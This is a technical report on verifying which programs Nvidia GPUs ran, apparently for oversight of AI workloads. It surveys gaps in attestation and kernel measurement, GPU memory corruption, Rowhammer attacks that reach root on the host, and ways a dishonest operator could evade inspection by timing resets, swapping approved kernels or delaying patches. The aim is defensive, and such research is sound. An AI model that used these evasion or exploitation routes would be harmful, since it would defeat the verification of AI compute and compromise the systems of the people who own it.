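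Rowe's theorem would help only if the GPU also had a well-protected component that measures the others while they run. The Foundation Security Processor starts before the GSP and checks its loader, but Nvidia has not described it as repeating the check later. Researchers have tried placing the measuring component outside the GPU. Gu and colleagues mention SAGE, a research system that uses an Intel enclave on the host to establish a root of trust on the GPU.

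### What a reset, a driver reload or a new session renews

A full reset renews the most, because the GPU measures its firmware and derives its attestation key again. Gu and colleagues also describe a soft reset, in which the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the host can see it. Malware that existed only in the GPU's memory should not survive this. But a reset provides no evidence of what happened before it, and it clears any record that covers only the time since the last reset. An operator with something to hide would therefore want a reset shortly before an inspection. The GPU may also reload the same flawed firmware, so an intruder can try the same attack again.

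Reloading the driver can change the GSP's firmware to another signed version, since the two ship together. The GPU's report doesn't cover the driver's code on the host, so it can't be used to establish whether the driver is genuine.

A new session renews only the encryption keys. The driver and the GPU agree on a new shared secret and use it to derive the keys that protect the traffic between them. The GSP handles the GPU's side of this exchange, so a hijacked GSP could presumably complete it, leaving the verifier with an encrypted connection to a compromised GPU.

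A verifier can still use resets to narrow the gap. For a two-hour job, it could require a reset immediately beforehand, then obtain one report before the job starts and another when it ends. An intruder who had been in the GPU for weeks would have to get back in during those two hours. The model has to be loaded again after the reset, which takes time. The verifier also needs to know that nobody reset the GPU halfway through. A session that stays open is some evidence of this, because a reset deletes its keys. However, the other end of the session is in the confidential virtual machine, so an outside verifier has to rely on that machine to report whether the session stayed open.

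### Why boot measurement is still worth having

Without secure and measured boot, an intruder who rewrites the firmware in a GPU's flash memory could stay for the life of the card after a single break-in. Secure boot rejects firmware that lacks a valid signature, and measured boot reveals signed but unexpected firmware because its measurement doesn't match the expected value. The intruder can then only attack running software, and those attacks should end at the next reset. If the operator resets its GPUs every week, an intruder who wants to stay for a year has to break in 52 times, and each attempt might fail or attract attention.

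The other methods also need a known starting point. A record showing that code hasn't changed since Monday is useful only if the verifier knows what the code was on Monday. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues therefore suggest that, where timing is critical, a device should attest all its code at boot and only the last-change field after that. A known clean state also matters after an attack. Doku and Dinda point out that, without one, organizations facing skilled attackers may have to treat a device as permanently untrusted and replace it.

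These benefits are largest against an outsider who has to find a way in each time. An adversarial operator already controls the host and decides when its GPUs reset. Once it has a working attack, it can run the attack automatically after every reset, so each repeat takes almost no effort.

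## Finding out which program the GPU ran

Nvidia designed its firmware to run whatever program the user submits, so an operator can declare one program and run another on approved firmware without exploiting a flaw. The GPU's report will look the same in both cases because it has no entry for application code. To know which program ran, a verifier has to trace it from the developer's source code to the GPU's cores and find where someone could have changed it.

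### From source code to a running kernel

Programmers usually write kernels for Nvidia GPUs in CUDA, which extends C and C++. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) reports that a compiler translates this source code first into PTX, an intermediate code that is stable across GPU generations, and then into SASS, the machine code for a particular generation. The second translation can happen in advance or when the program launches the kernel. The program file that runs on the host also contains the kernels.

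When the program calls for a kernel, Nvidia's runtime library picks the version that suits the GPU, copies it into GPU memory and submits a launch command to the driver. The command specifies how many threads to start and how to group them. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz et al., 2026) points out that the runtime never verifies that the kernel it dispatches is the intended one. Five of the paper's six authors work at Nvidia, so they are unlikely to have misread the company's closed software.

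| Step | Who could change the kernel | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The developer | Nothing |
| Compilation in advance | Whoever controls the compiler | Nothing |
| Storage on the host | Anyone who can edit the program file | A measurement of the virtual machine or container, if it covers that file |
| Compilation at launch | The application, which supplies the PTX, or the driver, which compiles it | Nothing |
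| Copying to the GPU | The application or the driver | Nothing, although encryption in confidential mode stops the host from altering the copy on its way |
| Storage in GPU memory | Other code running in the same GPU program | Nothing |
| Dispatch | The application or the driver, which can pick another kernel or other settings | Nothing |

Gu and colleagues note that the confidential virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU. This makes it the natural place to measure them. Compilation at launch complicates the measurement, because the same PTX can produce different machine code for a different GPU generation or with a different compiler version. With 200 kernels, three generations and five compiler versions, a verifier might need 3,000 reference values to recognize the machine code. Measuring the PTX instead requires only 200 reference values, but the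 verifier then has to trust the compiler.

### Inference and fine-tuning on the same GPU

Suppose an operator starts an H100 on Monday, obtains a valid report and uses the GPU to answer users' requests. On Tuesday evening, without resetting the GPU, it begins fine-tuning the same model, which means training it further on new examples. Almost everything about the computation changes:

| | Inference | Fine-tuning |
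|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Compute the model's output | Compute the output, then work out how to correct the weights and update them |
| Weights | Loaded once, then only read | Rewritten at every step |
| Data | Users' prompts | Training examples |
| Launch settings | Sized for incoming requests | Sized for batches of examples |

Launching a kernel or copying weights into memory doesn't change the measurements that the GPU made when it started. A new nonce on Tuesday night would only produce a new signature over the same hashes. Even a reset between the two jobs wouldn't distinguish them, because the GPU would load the same firmware again.

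Inference and training also have more in common than the table shows. Suppose a model has a single weight, 2. For an input of 3, inference multiplies the two and returns 6. To train the model toward an answer of 7, the GPU computes the error, 6 − 7 = −1, and multiplies it by the input to get −3. It then subtracts a tenth of that from the weight, which becomes 2.3, so the next answer is 6.9. Both jobs rely on multiplication, and in a real model they can use the same matrix-multiplication kernel. A list of the kernels that ran would therefore help the verifier, but the verifier would also need to know what data the kernels worked on and where the results went.

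### Five ways to change what runs

Lindenmeier and colleagues divide attacks on programs that use both a CPU and a GPU into five classes:

- **Class A:** hijacking the program on the CPU
- **Class B:** hijacking a kernel while it runs on the GPU
- **Class C:** altering a kernel before it reaches the GPU
- **Class D:** substituting one legitimate kernel for another
- **Class E:** changing the launch settings

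They assume an attacker who exploits a bug in the application on a machine whose operating system, driver and CUDA runtime are trustworthy. A dishonest operator can carry out the last three more easily, by editing its own software, so for a verifier these classes are mainly a list of what the evidence has to cover.

An altered kernel leaves no trace in a record of the CPU's execution, because the CPU handles kernels as data. If an attacker changes only the kernel's arithmetic and not its branches, a record of its execution path on the GPU also looks normal. Catching such a change requires measuring the kernel itself. WarpGuard does this, but its prototype shows that a measurement can cover too little. Lindenmeier and colleagues write that their hash covers every byte of the instructions, yet they define it over only each instruction's position and its opcode, the code for the operation to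 perform. By that definition, changing a constant from 1 to 0 might leave the hash unchanged. They also use a fast 64-bit hash that isn't designed to stop someone from deliberately constructing a match.

Even if every kernel is measured perfectly, a verifier that only checks kernels against an approved list can't detect when an attacker swaps one approved kernel for another. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries several vision models. An attacker replaces the obstacle detector with another of the robot's own models, whose kernel is also genuine but which reports "no obstacle" for most images. To detect the swap, the verifier needs a rule specifying which kernels may run at each point where the CPU program launches one.

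Launch settings need a rule as well. If each thread processes one number, a kernel launched with 512 threads processes only half of 1,024 numbers, even though the kernel is unmodified and every thread follows a permitted path. WarpGuard's rules therefore cover the number and grouping of threads. They do not cover the kernel's other arguments, such as the address of the weights, so an approved kernel with approved settings could still run on the wrong model.

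WarpGuard also traces execution on both processors, but its researchers tested detection only for GPU hijacking, on a small embedded board. They argue from the design that it would catch the last three classes. In the prototype, a person has to compare the launch records with the rules.

### Hijacking a kernel on the GPU

Most CPU systems ensure that a page of memory is never both writable and executable, so an attacker who writes data into a program's memory can't run it as code. Lindenmeier and colleagues state that Nvidia's GPU memory has no execute-permission bit, so a GPU can run code from an ordinary data buffer.

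Guo and colleagues extracted the page tables from a GPU's memory and found no field for execute permission. The tables had a read-only bit, but the driver left it unset even for pages of code. They also found that kernels sometimes store a return address, which determines where execution continues after a function ends, in the same area as the function's local variables. A kernel that writes past the end of a local array can therefore overwrite that address. They confirmed the problem on several newer GPU generations, naming Volta, Turing, Ampere and Ada Lovelace, but not Hopper. Earlier studies on older GPUs had concluded that such attacks were impractical.

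In their main test, a remote user sent malicious requests to an image-recognition service. The researchers had planted the necessary bug in the service because they hadn't found one in existing AI frameworks. The requests let them run their own code on the GPU and overwrite the model's weights. Changing 10% of the weights in the first layer cut one model's accuracy from 87% to 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories. The weights stayed in memory between requests, so other users would have received wrong answers too. An attack that only reused fragments of existing code gave them less control. In one model it overwrote the whole first layer, but accuracy fell only from 94% to 89%.

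Measurements at load time would have missed both attacks. In a follow-up, *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025) conclude that GPUs urgently need protections suited to their architecture. One candidate is a tool for catching memory corruption on Nvidia GPUs, described in *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It slowed the 44 programs tested, including language models, by 13% on average.

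A bug that lets an operator hijack a running program becomes useful to the operator once the verifier requires a measured program, because the hijack leaves the measurement unchanged. Without that requirement, the operator can run any program it likes and doesn't need the bug.

### Measuring the virtual machine, the container and the weights

The most developed way to identify a workload is to continue the boot chain upward through the confidential virtual machine. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a working example, in the service whose audit found unmeasured configuration settings. The chain has three stages:

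1. The AMD processor measures the virtual machine's firmware, operating-system kernel, start-up options and a small initial file system.
2. The initial file system contains the hash of the main file system and checks it.
3. Software in the main file system checks the containers (packages that hold an application and the files it needs), the models and the prompts before loading them.

Meta also measures an "LLM runtime kernel cache," which probably holds precompiled GPU kernels. If it does, the chain of measurements includes the code that runs on the GPU.

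The hash of each item must appear in a log that another company, Cloudflare, maintains. A user's phone checks for proof of this before it connects, so Meta cannot secretly give one user a different version. The log doesn't show what each item does. Meta has committed to releasing the code to eligible researchers, but it keeps the models and system prompts private, so an outsider can confirm that Meta registered a particular model or prompt file but not what the file contains. Meta also releases a new base image every week, so a reviewer would have a new version to examine each week.

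A reviewer who reads the source code still has to show that the measured image was built from it, ideally by rebuilding the image and getting the same hash. Trail of Bits' full audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), lists the lack of reproducible images as an obstacle to outside review. In its later summary, Trail of Bits credits Meta with progress but still considers full reproducibility difficult.

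The start-up command needs measuring too, since its options can change which model the server software loads and which features it turns on. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that includes the container's hash, its start-up command and its attached storage in the virtual machine's attestation. The measured container holds the expected hashes of the weights, and a loader starts the model only if the weight files match them. Whoever builds the container chooses these expected hashes, so the verifier has to check that choice.

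*Attestable Audit* (2026) suggests a way to check models whose owners won't reveal the weights. An open-source server computes the hash of whatever weights it loads and adds it to the signed evidence. The verifier can trust the hash because it can read and attest the server's code. An auditing program in another enclave tests the same weights and certifies the result, such as a score on a security benchmark. The verifier then looks for a certificate that matches the hash, so it doesn't need to see the weights or keep its own list of acceptable models.

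These checks need not add much delay. *EnclaveX* reports that attesting the application adds about 1% to the time needed to attest the virtual machine and GPU. The test used a program that exits immediately, so this figure doesn't include the time to hash a large model.

A hash of the weights also has a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the model once at start-up and reuses the result in the evidence for every later answer. If the operator in the earlier example fine-tuned its model in memory, the hash would still identify Monday's weights. The start-up hash is good evidence of which weights produced a later answer only if the measured server cannot update the weights and nobody hijacks the server.

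### Checking a kernel on the GPU itself

A measurement in the virtual machine identifies what the host meant to send, but the driver could still send something else. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, check the kernel after it reaches the GPU, without relying on any secret key inside the chip. An Intel enclave on the host manages the process:

1. The enclave loads a checking program onto the GPU and sends it random challenges.
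2. The checking program computes a checksum of its own code, keeping the GPU as busy as possible, while the enclave times it.
3. If the answer is correct and on time, the checking program hashes the user's kernel together with a new random number, and the enclave compares the result with the expected value.
4. The checking program calls the kernel directly, so the GPU cannot schedule another kernel in between.

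The timing should expose a modified checking program, because faking the right answer takes extra instructions. On an A100, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers rejected any run over 0.4964 seconds. When they added one instruction that did nothing, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

That test left out an important defense in SAGE's design, which is code that modifies itself as it runs. This is meant to stop an attacker from running an altered checking program while computing the checksum over a clean copy. The version with self-modifying code used only 75% of the GPU's peak performance, leaving some capacity that an attacker could exploit. Another version reached 100%, but the host then needed 8 to 39 minutes to check the answer. The prototype therefore doesn't show that the complete defense works at a practical speed.

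SAGE also requires a trustworthy driver and CUDA runtime, and the enclave needs the GPU's exact model and clock speed. The enclave holds the reference value for the kernel, so an outside verifier must attest the enclave and find out who supplied that value. Running a different kernel means starting again from the first step. One benchmark that Lindenmeier and colleagues used launches kernels 7,901 times in about half a second, so a half-second check before each launch would add over an hour.

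### Analyzing kernels before they run

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) doesn't need a reference value for every kernel because it doesn't try to recognize them. Before loading a kernel, the system analyzes its machine code and tries to prove that it will access only permitted memory and jump only to valid points in its own code. The analysis runs inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, and other software monitors the driver, so neither the compiler nor the driver has to be trusted.

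One Honeycomb example is a kernel that fills a stretch of memory. It runs 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each of the 32,768 threads writes a 4-byte number, for a total of 131,072 bytes. The kernel is safe as long as its starting address leaves that much room before the end of the program's own memory. Honeycomb proves this once, when the kernel loads. At each launch, it checks the actual address and settings against that condition and rejects any that would make the kernel unsafe. It also rejects self-modifying code and jumps to addresses calculated at run time. If a memory address depends on the data, the developer has to add a check to the kernel.

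The Honeycomb prototype ran on a consumer AMD card and slowed language-model workloads by about 2%. The 23 test applications included inference with existing models and the training of a small GPT model. Honeycomb accepted both because they were safe, so passing its analysis is no evidence of which one an operator ran. The verifier needs reference values only for Honeycomb's own components, but the assurance it gets about how kernels behave doesn't identify them.

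### Code that arrives after the measurement

All of these methods have trouble with software that loads more code after it has been measured. A measurement of the Python interpreter doesn't identify a script that the interpreter downloads an hour later. Similarly, a measured server can load an unmeasured plug-in. Model files can also contain code. The WhatsApp audit found that the servers stored and loaded their models as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when loaded. A measurement of the whole file covers that code, but a reviewer who assumes the file holds only numbers may approve it without checking for code.

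AI frameworks such as PyTorch can generate new GPU kernels while they run. WarpGuard cannot cover these because it needs a list of permitted kernels in advance. Honeycomb might handle them better, since it analyzes whatever machine code it receives, provided the generated code meets its restrictions. An operator can also compile all the kernels beforehand, measure them and turn off run-time compilation. For interpreters and plug-ins, the operator can similarly use an image that runs only code it has already measured. The verifier then has to read the source to confirm that the image blocks unmeasured code.

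Some programs can be put to a different use without new code, because their input determines what they compute. For example, a measured server might accept any two matrices and return their product. An operator could use it for inference, or send it the multiplications for a training run and update the weights on another machine. The server's hash would be correct in both cases. A verifier could require a narrower program, such as one that loads a fixed model and accepts only text, or ask for evidence of the inputs as well.

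## Judging whether drivers, firmware or GPU memory were compromised after boot

A valid signature on a driver or firmware image shows who released it, but the code may still have bugs. When someone finds a flaw in a release that Nvidia has already signed, the release's signature and measurement stay the same.

Attackers often take over signed code by giving it bad data. Suppose a driver reserves space for 16 entries and receives a message labeled as holding 17. If the programmer forgot to check the label, the driver copies the last entry over whatever comes next in memory. If that happens to be the address of the next function to run, the sender controls what the driver does, even though the driver's code is still exactly as Nvidia signed it. In another common bug, called use-after-free, a program keeps using memory after giving it up, and an attacker fills that memory with their own data.

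After a machine with an Nvidia GPU has booted, an attacker could look for exploitable bugs in the host software or in the firmware of the GPU's microcontrollers. They could also corrupt the GPU's memory through a weakness in the memory chips, without changing any code. The GPU's attestation report would reveal none of these attacks.

### The driver and the host software around it

The core of Nvidia's driver runs inside the operating system's kernel, so an attacker who takes it over controls the host, or the virtual machine if the driver runs in one. Every program that uses the GPU sends requests to the driver, so an ordinary user has many chances to find a request that the driver handles badly.

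On September 30, 2026, Nvidia disclosed 114 vulnerabilities in its GPU software. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) attributes 98 of them to the display driver, which also runs Nvidia's data-center cards. Of those 98, 63 are rated high severity and 35 medium. Some are in the driver's kernel code and others in firmware. Depending on the flaw, an attacker could run code, gain privileges, read or alter data, or crash the machine.

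The other 16 flaws are in vGPU, Nvidia's software for dividing a GPU among several virtual machines. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that the worst of these scores 9.9 out of 10 for severity and affects the component that manages vGPUs on a Linux host. HardverFokusz.hu describes the update as being for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, which are older than Hopper, while Security NEXT notes that which flaws are relevant depends on the user's set-up. The figure of 98 is therefore an upper limit for any one machine, and a verifier has to look up which flaws apply to that machine's GPU and driver.

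TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* describes an earlier update that fixed only 14 flaws, the worst of them a use-after-free bug with a score of 8.8. The higher number in September may reflect more people or better tools looking for bugs, not necessarily a worse driver. Either way, the flaws were already in software that people were using. A GPU that passed every attestation check in mid-September could have been attached to a host whose driver had dozens of serious bugs.

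Privileged host software other than the driver can also be compromised. Data centers often run programs in containers, which share the host's operating-system kernel, so a program that escapes its container can take over the whole machine. Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU, does part of this work on the host with full privileges. In July 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that let a container's image supply settings to this privileged step. A malicious image could use the flaw to run code on the host as root, the account with unlimited rights. The attack doesn't change the GPU's firmware, so the GPU's report would look the same before and after it.

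If the container runs inside a confidential virtual machine, an attacker who escapes the container reaches that virtual machine, not the physical host. This protects other customers, but it is still a serious failure for a verifier, because the attacker now controls the environment whose launch measurement the verifier relied on, and that measurement hasn't changed.

### Firmware on the GPU's microcontrollers

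threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* (2021) describes the firmware for the GSP, a processor on the GPU, as a 34-megabyte program that takes over a significant portion of the driver's work. According to *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* of NVIDIA's driver manual, this can improve performance because the GSP reaches the GPU's internal hardware faster than the host can.

The GSP needs extensive powers to do this work. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the privileged parts of the GPU, which have powers like the kernel driver's, such as access to all of the GPU's memory. An attacker who controlled the GSP could presumably read or replace the model, its inputs and the kernels that process them.

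The GSP also accepts a wide range of input. Gu and colleagues extracted the formats of 1,588 commands for the interface between the driver and the GSP, and the code that handles each command could have a bug like the unchecked 17th entry. The driver and the GSP exchange these commands and the replies through queues in host memory that confidential computing does not protect. An operator who controls the host can access that memory, so the driver and the GSP firmware both have to check whatever they read from it.

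Published flaws show that Nvidia's firmware has the same kinds of bugs as other software:

- Aqua Security's *CVE-2017-0352* (2017) records a firmware flaw that could let the CPU access sensitive GPU control registers, which an attacker could use to gain privileges.
- GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists a flaw in the SROOT firmware of the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop AI computer, that could cause the firmware to reuse a resource.
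- The September 2026 disclosure includes flaws in firmware as well as in the driver.

None of these records describes a takeover of the GSP on a data-center GPU. That is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders have limited means of looking for one. Nvidia distributes the GSP's firmware as a file, so researchers can disassemble it, but the file that threedots.ovh examined had been stripped of the names that help a reader follow a program. Other components are harder to study. Gu and colleagues point out that parts of Nvidia's confidential computing system exist only as compiled programs or inside the chip. The GSP is also one of many such processors. In the DEF CON talk *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (2025), Nvidia's engineers said that each chipset contains 10 to 40 of the company's own RISC-V cores.

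A GPU's memory isolation can depend on the firmware of its microcontroller. *FAARM* (2025) describes MOLE, an attack on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. Researchers had designed enclaves for these GPUs that isolate memory but trust the microcontroller's firmware. An attacker who controls the operating system's kernel can load malicious firmware onto the microcontroller and bypass the isolation. *FAARM* proposes checking the firmware's signature before any protected work begins. Nvidia's GPUs already do this, so MOLE would not work on them in the same form. An attacker would need to find a bug in firmware that Nvidia had signed, and the memory isolation might then fail as it did on Mali.

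### Rowhammer and GPU page tables

An attacker can also change what a GPU does without finding any bug in its firmware. Ordinary memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. Reading a row many times rapidly makes charge leak from the cells in neighboring rows. If enough leaks before the chip next refreshes the cell, a 1 can become a 0 or the reverse. This effect, called *Rowhammer*, lets an attacker change data in a row they don't have permission to write to, as long as they can read the rows beside it.

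*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the effect on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. The attack caused eight bit flips across the four memory banks it tested. It used flips like these to damage the weights of AI models, but couldn't control the effects. GPUBreach can do much more with a single flip by aiming it at a *page table*.

A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. It also keeps programs apart, since a program cannot reach a location its own table doesn't list. Suppose an entry directs a program to page 37, which is 100101 in binary. If the second digit flips, the entry reads 110101, and the program reaches page 53, which might belong to another program. If page 53 holds part of the first program's own page table, that program can add any location to the table and so read or write all of the GPU's memory.

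Nvidia's driver normally keeps page tables away from users' data, which should make them hard to corrupt. But Lin and colleagues found that the driver places new tables among the data once the tables' initial region fills up, and that an ordinary program can influence where they go. They tested six banks of an RTX A6000 and found 34 bit flips, nine of which were suitable for the attack. Finding a suitable flip took about three hours on average, and the attack then took 17 seconds on average.

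The attacker must be able to run ordinary CUDA code on the GPU, but doesn't need administrator rights. The card's memory must be vulnerable to Rowhammer, and error correction must be off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out cards of this type with error correction off by default. Turning error correction on takes 6.25% of the memory, leaving 45 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and can slow the card by up to 10%.

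The researchers used their control of the GPU's memory to spy on other programs. They recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000 runs of a key-exchange program, even though each key stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond. These were an application's keys, not the key a GPU uses to sign its attestation reports. The researchers also copied a language model's weights from a running server.

### The altered cuBLAS branch

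The most instructive result for a verifier involved cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of kernels for matrix arithmetic, which PyTorch and other AI frameworks rely on. In the copy of cuBLAS already in the GPU's memory, Lin and colleagues replaced one branch instruction, which makes a program jump to another part of its code when some condition holds, with an instruction that does nothing, so the jump never happened.

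They measured the effect on five image-recognition models. Accuracy fell from 80.28% to 0.10% for ResNet50, from 56.68% to 0.12% for AlexNet, and to 0.10% for the other three. The standard version of the test has 1,000 categories, so these scores are about what random guessing would get. The models still ran without crashing and gave answers in the correct form, and their running time changed by less than 7%.

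To find the right instruction, the researchers first altered branches at random from the 5,436 candidates in the library code, but none of 1,000 attempts had this effect. They then disabled large blocks of code to see which ones affected the models' accuracy, and narrowed the search to 25 branches in two kernels. The whole search took less than two hours. They did it in advance using only AlexNet, and altering the same branch then ruined all five models.

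The attack would not have changed any boot measurement, because it happened long after start-up and cuBLAS isn't part of the firmware that a GPU measures. Measuring the application wouldn't have helped either, because the library file on disk was intact. The model's weights were also intact, so a check that hashed them in GPU memory every minute would have passed each time. Lin and colleagues argue that altered code is harder to detect than altered weights because users cannot normally see the code on the GPU. When the program restarts, it loads a clean copy of the library, which should remove both the change and the evidence of it.

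An operator would have little reason to ruin its own model, but the researchers could write anything to the GPU's memory. In principle, someone with the same access could leave a measured inference program in place and replace the kernels it calls. Nobody has shown that this can turn a whole inference server into a training run, which would take far more than one altered instruction. Still, a verifier cannot treat the measurement of a program as proof of what the GPU computed if an attacker could write to that program's memory.

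A spot check using a few inputs whose correct answers the verifier knows could catch the cuBLAS change, because a model at 0.10% accuracy would fail almost immediately. A change that affected only some inputs could pass the check.

### From the GPU to the host

A GPU can read and write some of the host's memory directly, which is faster than having the CPU copy everything. Most servers have an IOMMU, hardware that limits each device to particular areas of host memory, to stop a malicious device from taking over the machine this way. Lin and colleagues left the IOMMU on and still obtained a root shell, a command line with unlimited rights on the host.

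They did it without breaking the IOMMU. The driver needs some memory where the GSP can leave messages, so the IOMMU correctly lets the GPU write there. The weakness was in the driver, which in dozens of places used values from the GPU without checking them. The researchers used their control of the GPU to forge a message labeled as longer than the driver's buffer, and the excess overwrote important data in the operating system's kernel. They assumed that the attacker could learn certain kernel addresses by other means, which earlier research has shown to be possible.

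This second stage doesn't depend on Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues confirmed it on two other GPUs, a laptop card and an L4 server card, by simulating the bit flips. It worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and Nvidia supports the 580 series for confidential computing on the H100. Anyone who gained similar control of a GPU by other means, such as a firmware bug, might be able to attack the host the same way. Attestation usually starts with the host, which then checks the GPU, so a flaw that lets the GPU take over the host undermines that check.

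The researchers told Nvidia about the attack in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. The researchers recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted and copy it to a private buffer for checking before use. This would block the route to the host but leave the GPU's memory exposed. To protect that memory, they suggest keeping page tables physically apart from users' data, or adding a cryptographic code to each table entry so that the GPU can detect changes.

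### Attacks that get past error correction

Nvidia has advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC) to protect against Rowhammer. ECC stores extra bits so the memory can repair small errors. The kind used in Nvidia's GDDR6 cards corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two, but it can make a mistake when three are wrong.

A simple code with the same properties stores each bit four times, so a 0 becomes 0000:

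| Flipped bits | Stored value | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Restores 0000, which is correct |
| 2 | 0011 | Detects an error but cannot tell which value was right |
| 3 | 0111 | "Restores" 1111, which is wrong, and reports no uncorrectable error |

Real ECC needs much less redundancy than this, but it has the same weakness. To exploit it, an attacker needs three flips close together, which was not possible with the eight isolated flips that *GPUHammer* found.

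*GPUThor* (2026), from the same University of Toronto team, made flips far more common. To counter Rowhammer, memory chips refresh the neighbors of any row that is accessed unusually often, and attackers access decoy rows to divert those refreshes. Earlier attacks on GPUs accessed the decoys about as often as the row that caused the flips. In GPUThor, the attacker concentrates on the row that causes the flips. This produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000. *GPUHammer* had produced 16, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). All four cards the team tested, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, were vulnerable.

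Most of these flips were still isolated. With ECC off, the four cards together produced 387 cases of two flips in one 16-byte block and only two cases of three. The team then turned ECC on and attacked one bank of an A6000 for a day. This produced 11 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it handled incorrectly without reporting it. The Hacker News reports that the team later gained root access to the host, reusing code from GPUBreach.

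Based on these numbers, ECC still seems useful even though it can fail. Each detected error stops every program on the card and leaves the card unusable until someone resets it. At the rate in this test, an attacker would cause about 11 such crashes for each silent error, and a silent error helps the attacker only if it occurs in the right place. The test covered only one bank for one day, so the true ratio could be quite different. But an attack on a card with ECC on is likely to be slow and easy to notice, while GPUBreach took 17 seconds on a card with ECC off.

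Two other attacks on Nvidia cards, GDDRHammer and GeForge, needed the IOMMU to be off, according to *GPUThor*. They are therefore a smaller threat to a well-configured server than GPUBreach, which worked with it on. GDDRHammer reached 758 bit flips per gigabyte, which The Hacker News describes as the strongest result before GPUThor.

### Whether this applies to data-center GPUs

All of these successful attacks were on cards with GDDR memory, mainly workstation cards. The H100 and Nvidia's other large data-center GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked inside the same package as the processor. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on the HBM of a data-center GPU. *GPUHammer* reports no bit flips in the four banks tested on an A100 with HBM2e memory and ECC off.

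That result is encouraging, but it comes from one card and an early method. The same test found no flips on an RTX 3080, which has GDDR6 like the vulnerable A6000, so a negative result on one card is weak evidence about other cards with the same type of memory. Better methods have since raised the count from 16 flips per gigabyte to 114,000 on the same model of card. Lin and colleagues note that Nvidia's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect. Newer memory such as HBM3 has additional error correction inside the chips, which they expect to reduce the threat without removing it.

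Rowhammer is a proven attack on a cluster of A6000s, but a verifier checking H100s can reasonably treat it as an undemonstrated possibility and worry more about driver and firmware bugs. This difference could matter for AI rules, because an operator might do some of its work on cheaper cards that the rules cover less strictly.

### What GPU confidential computing would block

GPU confidential computing blocks some of these attacks and leaves others in place:

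| Attack | Does confidential mode block it? |
|---|---|
| Another customer runs hostile code on the same GPU | Yes, because customers don't share the GPU |
| A compromised host driver reads or changes GPU memory | Yes, provided the GPU's own firmware works correctly |
| A program escapes from a container onto the host | It doesn't stop the escape, but the attacker only gains a host that the mode already distrusts |
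| A program escapes from a container inside the confidential virtual machine | No |
| An attacker exploits the driver inside the confidential virtual machine | No |
| An attacker exploits the GSP's firmware | No |
| Code inside the confidential virtual machine uses Rowhammer on the GPU | Unknown |

Lin and colleagues list the effect of confidential computing on GPUBreach as unknown. Their method of positioning page tables relies on unified memory, which lets the CPU and GPU share addresses and is still available in confidential mode. However, the A6000 doesn't support confidential mode, and most GPUs that support it have HBM, so a direct test would first need a way to cause bit flips in HBM.

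Forging messages to the driver may not require Rowhammer or any access to the GPU. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the protected environment and the operator is outside it, but the operator's machine still holds the message queues in unprotected memory, so the operator could try to tamper with them directly. Encrypting the messages prevents this only if the encryption covers every value the driver relies on, including the lengths, or the driver independently checks any value left out. An outside reviewer can look for gaps in this protection in the open-source part of Nvidia's driver, but not in the closed firmware that exchanges messages with it.

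### What a verifier can check

No routine check can show that an attacker didn't exploit an unknown bug, but a verifier can find out whether a machine had known weaknesses at the time of the computation and whether anyone could have exploited them.

A verifier can start with the driver version, but a higher number isn't always safer, because Nvidia maintains several driver branches at once and fixes each one separately. For Windows, HardverFokusz.hu lists 582.78, 610.88 and 616.56 as versions with the September 2026 fixes. A machine on 582.78 therefore has fixes that a machine on an early 610 release lacks. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, similarly warned its members in May about Linux branches 535, 580 and 595. A verifier should compare the version with the minimum for its branch and confirm that Nvidia still supports that branch.

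Nvidia's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, displays the version of the GSP's firmware, but an operator who controls the host can make it show any version. The GPU's signed report is better evidence of the firmware version, but to check the driver's code, the verifier needs a measurement from the host.

The verifier then has to match versions with dates. Suppose an operator installed the September 30 fixes on October 14. A job on September 20 ran on flawed software, but only someone who had found a flaw independently or heard about it privately could have exploited it. By October 7, anyone could read the list of flaws and compare the old and new drivers to locate them, so a job on that day deserves less confidence than the September 20 job. By October 20, the machine was safe from those flaws, provided the operator had loaded the new driver and not just copied it to the disk. An operator that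 wants a way into its own measured environment has a reason to delay updates, so the verifier should set a deadline for installing them.

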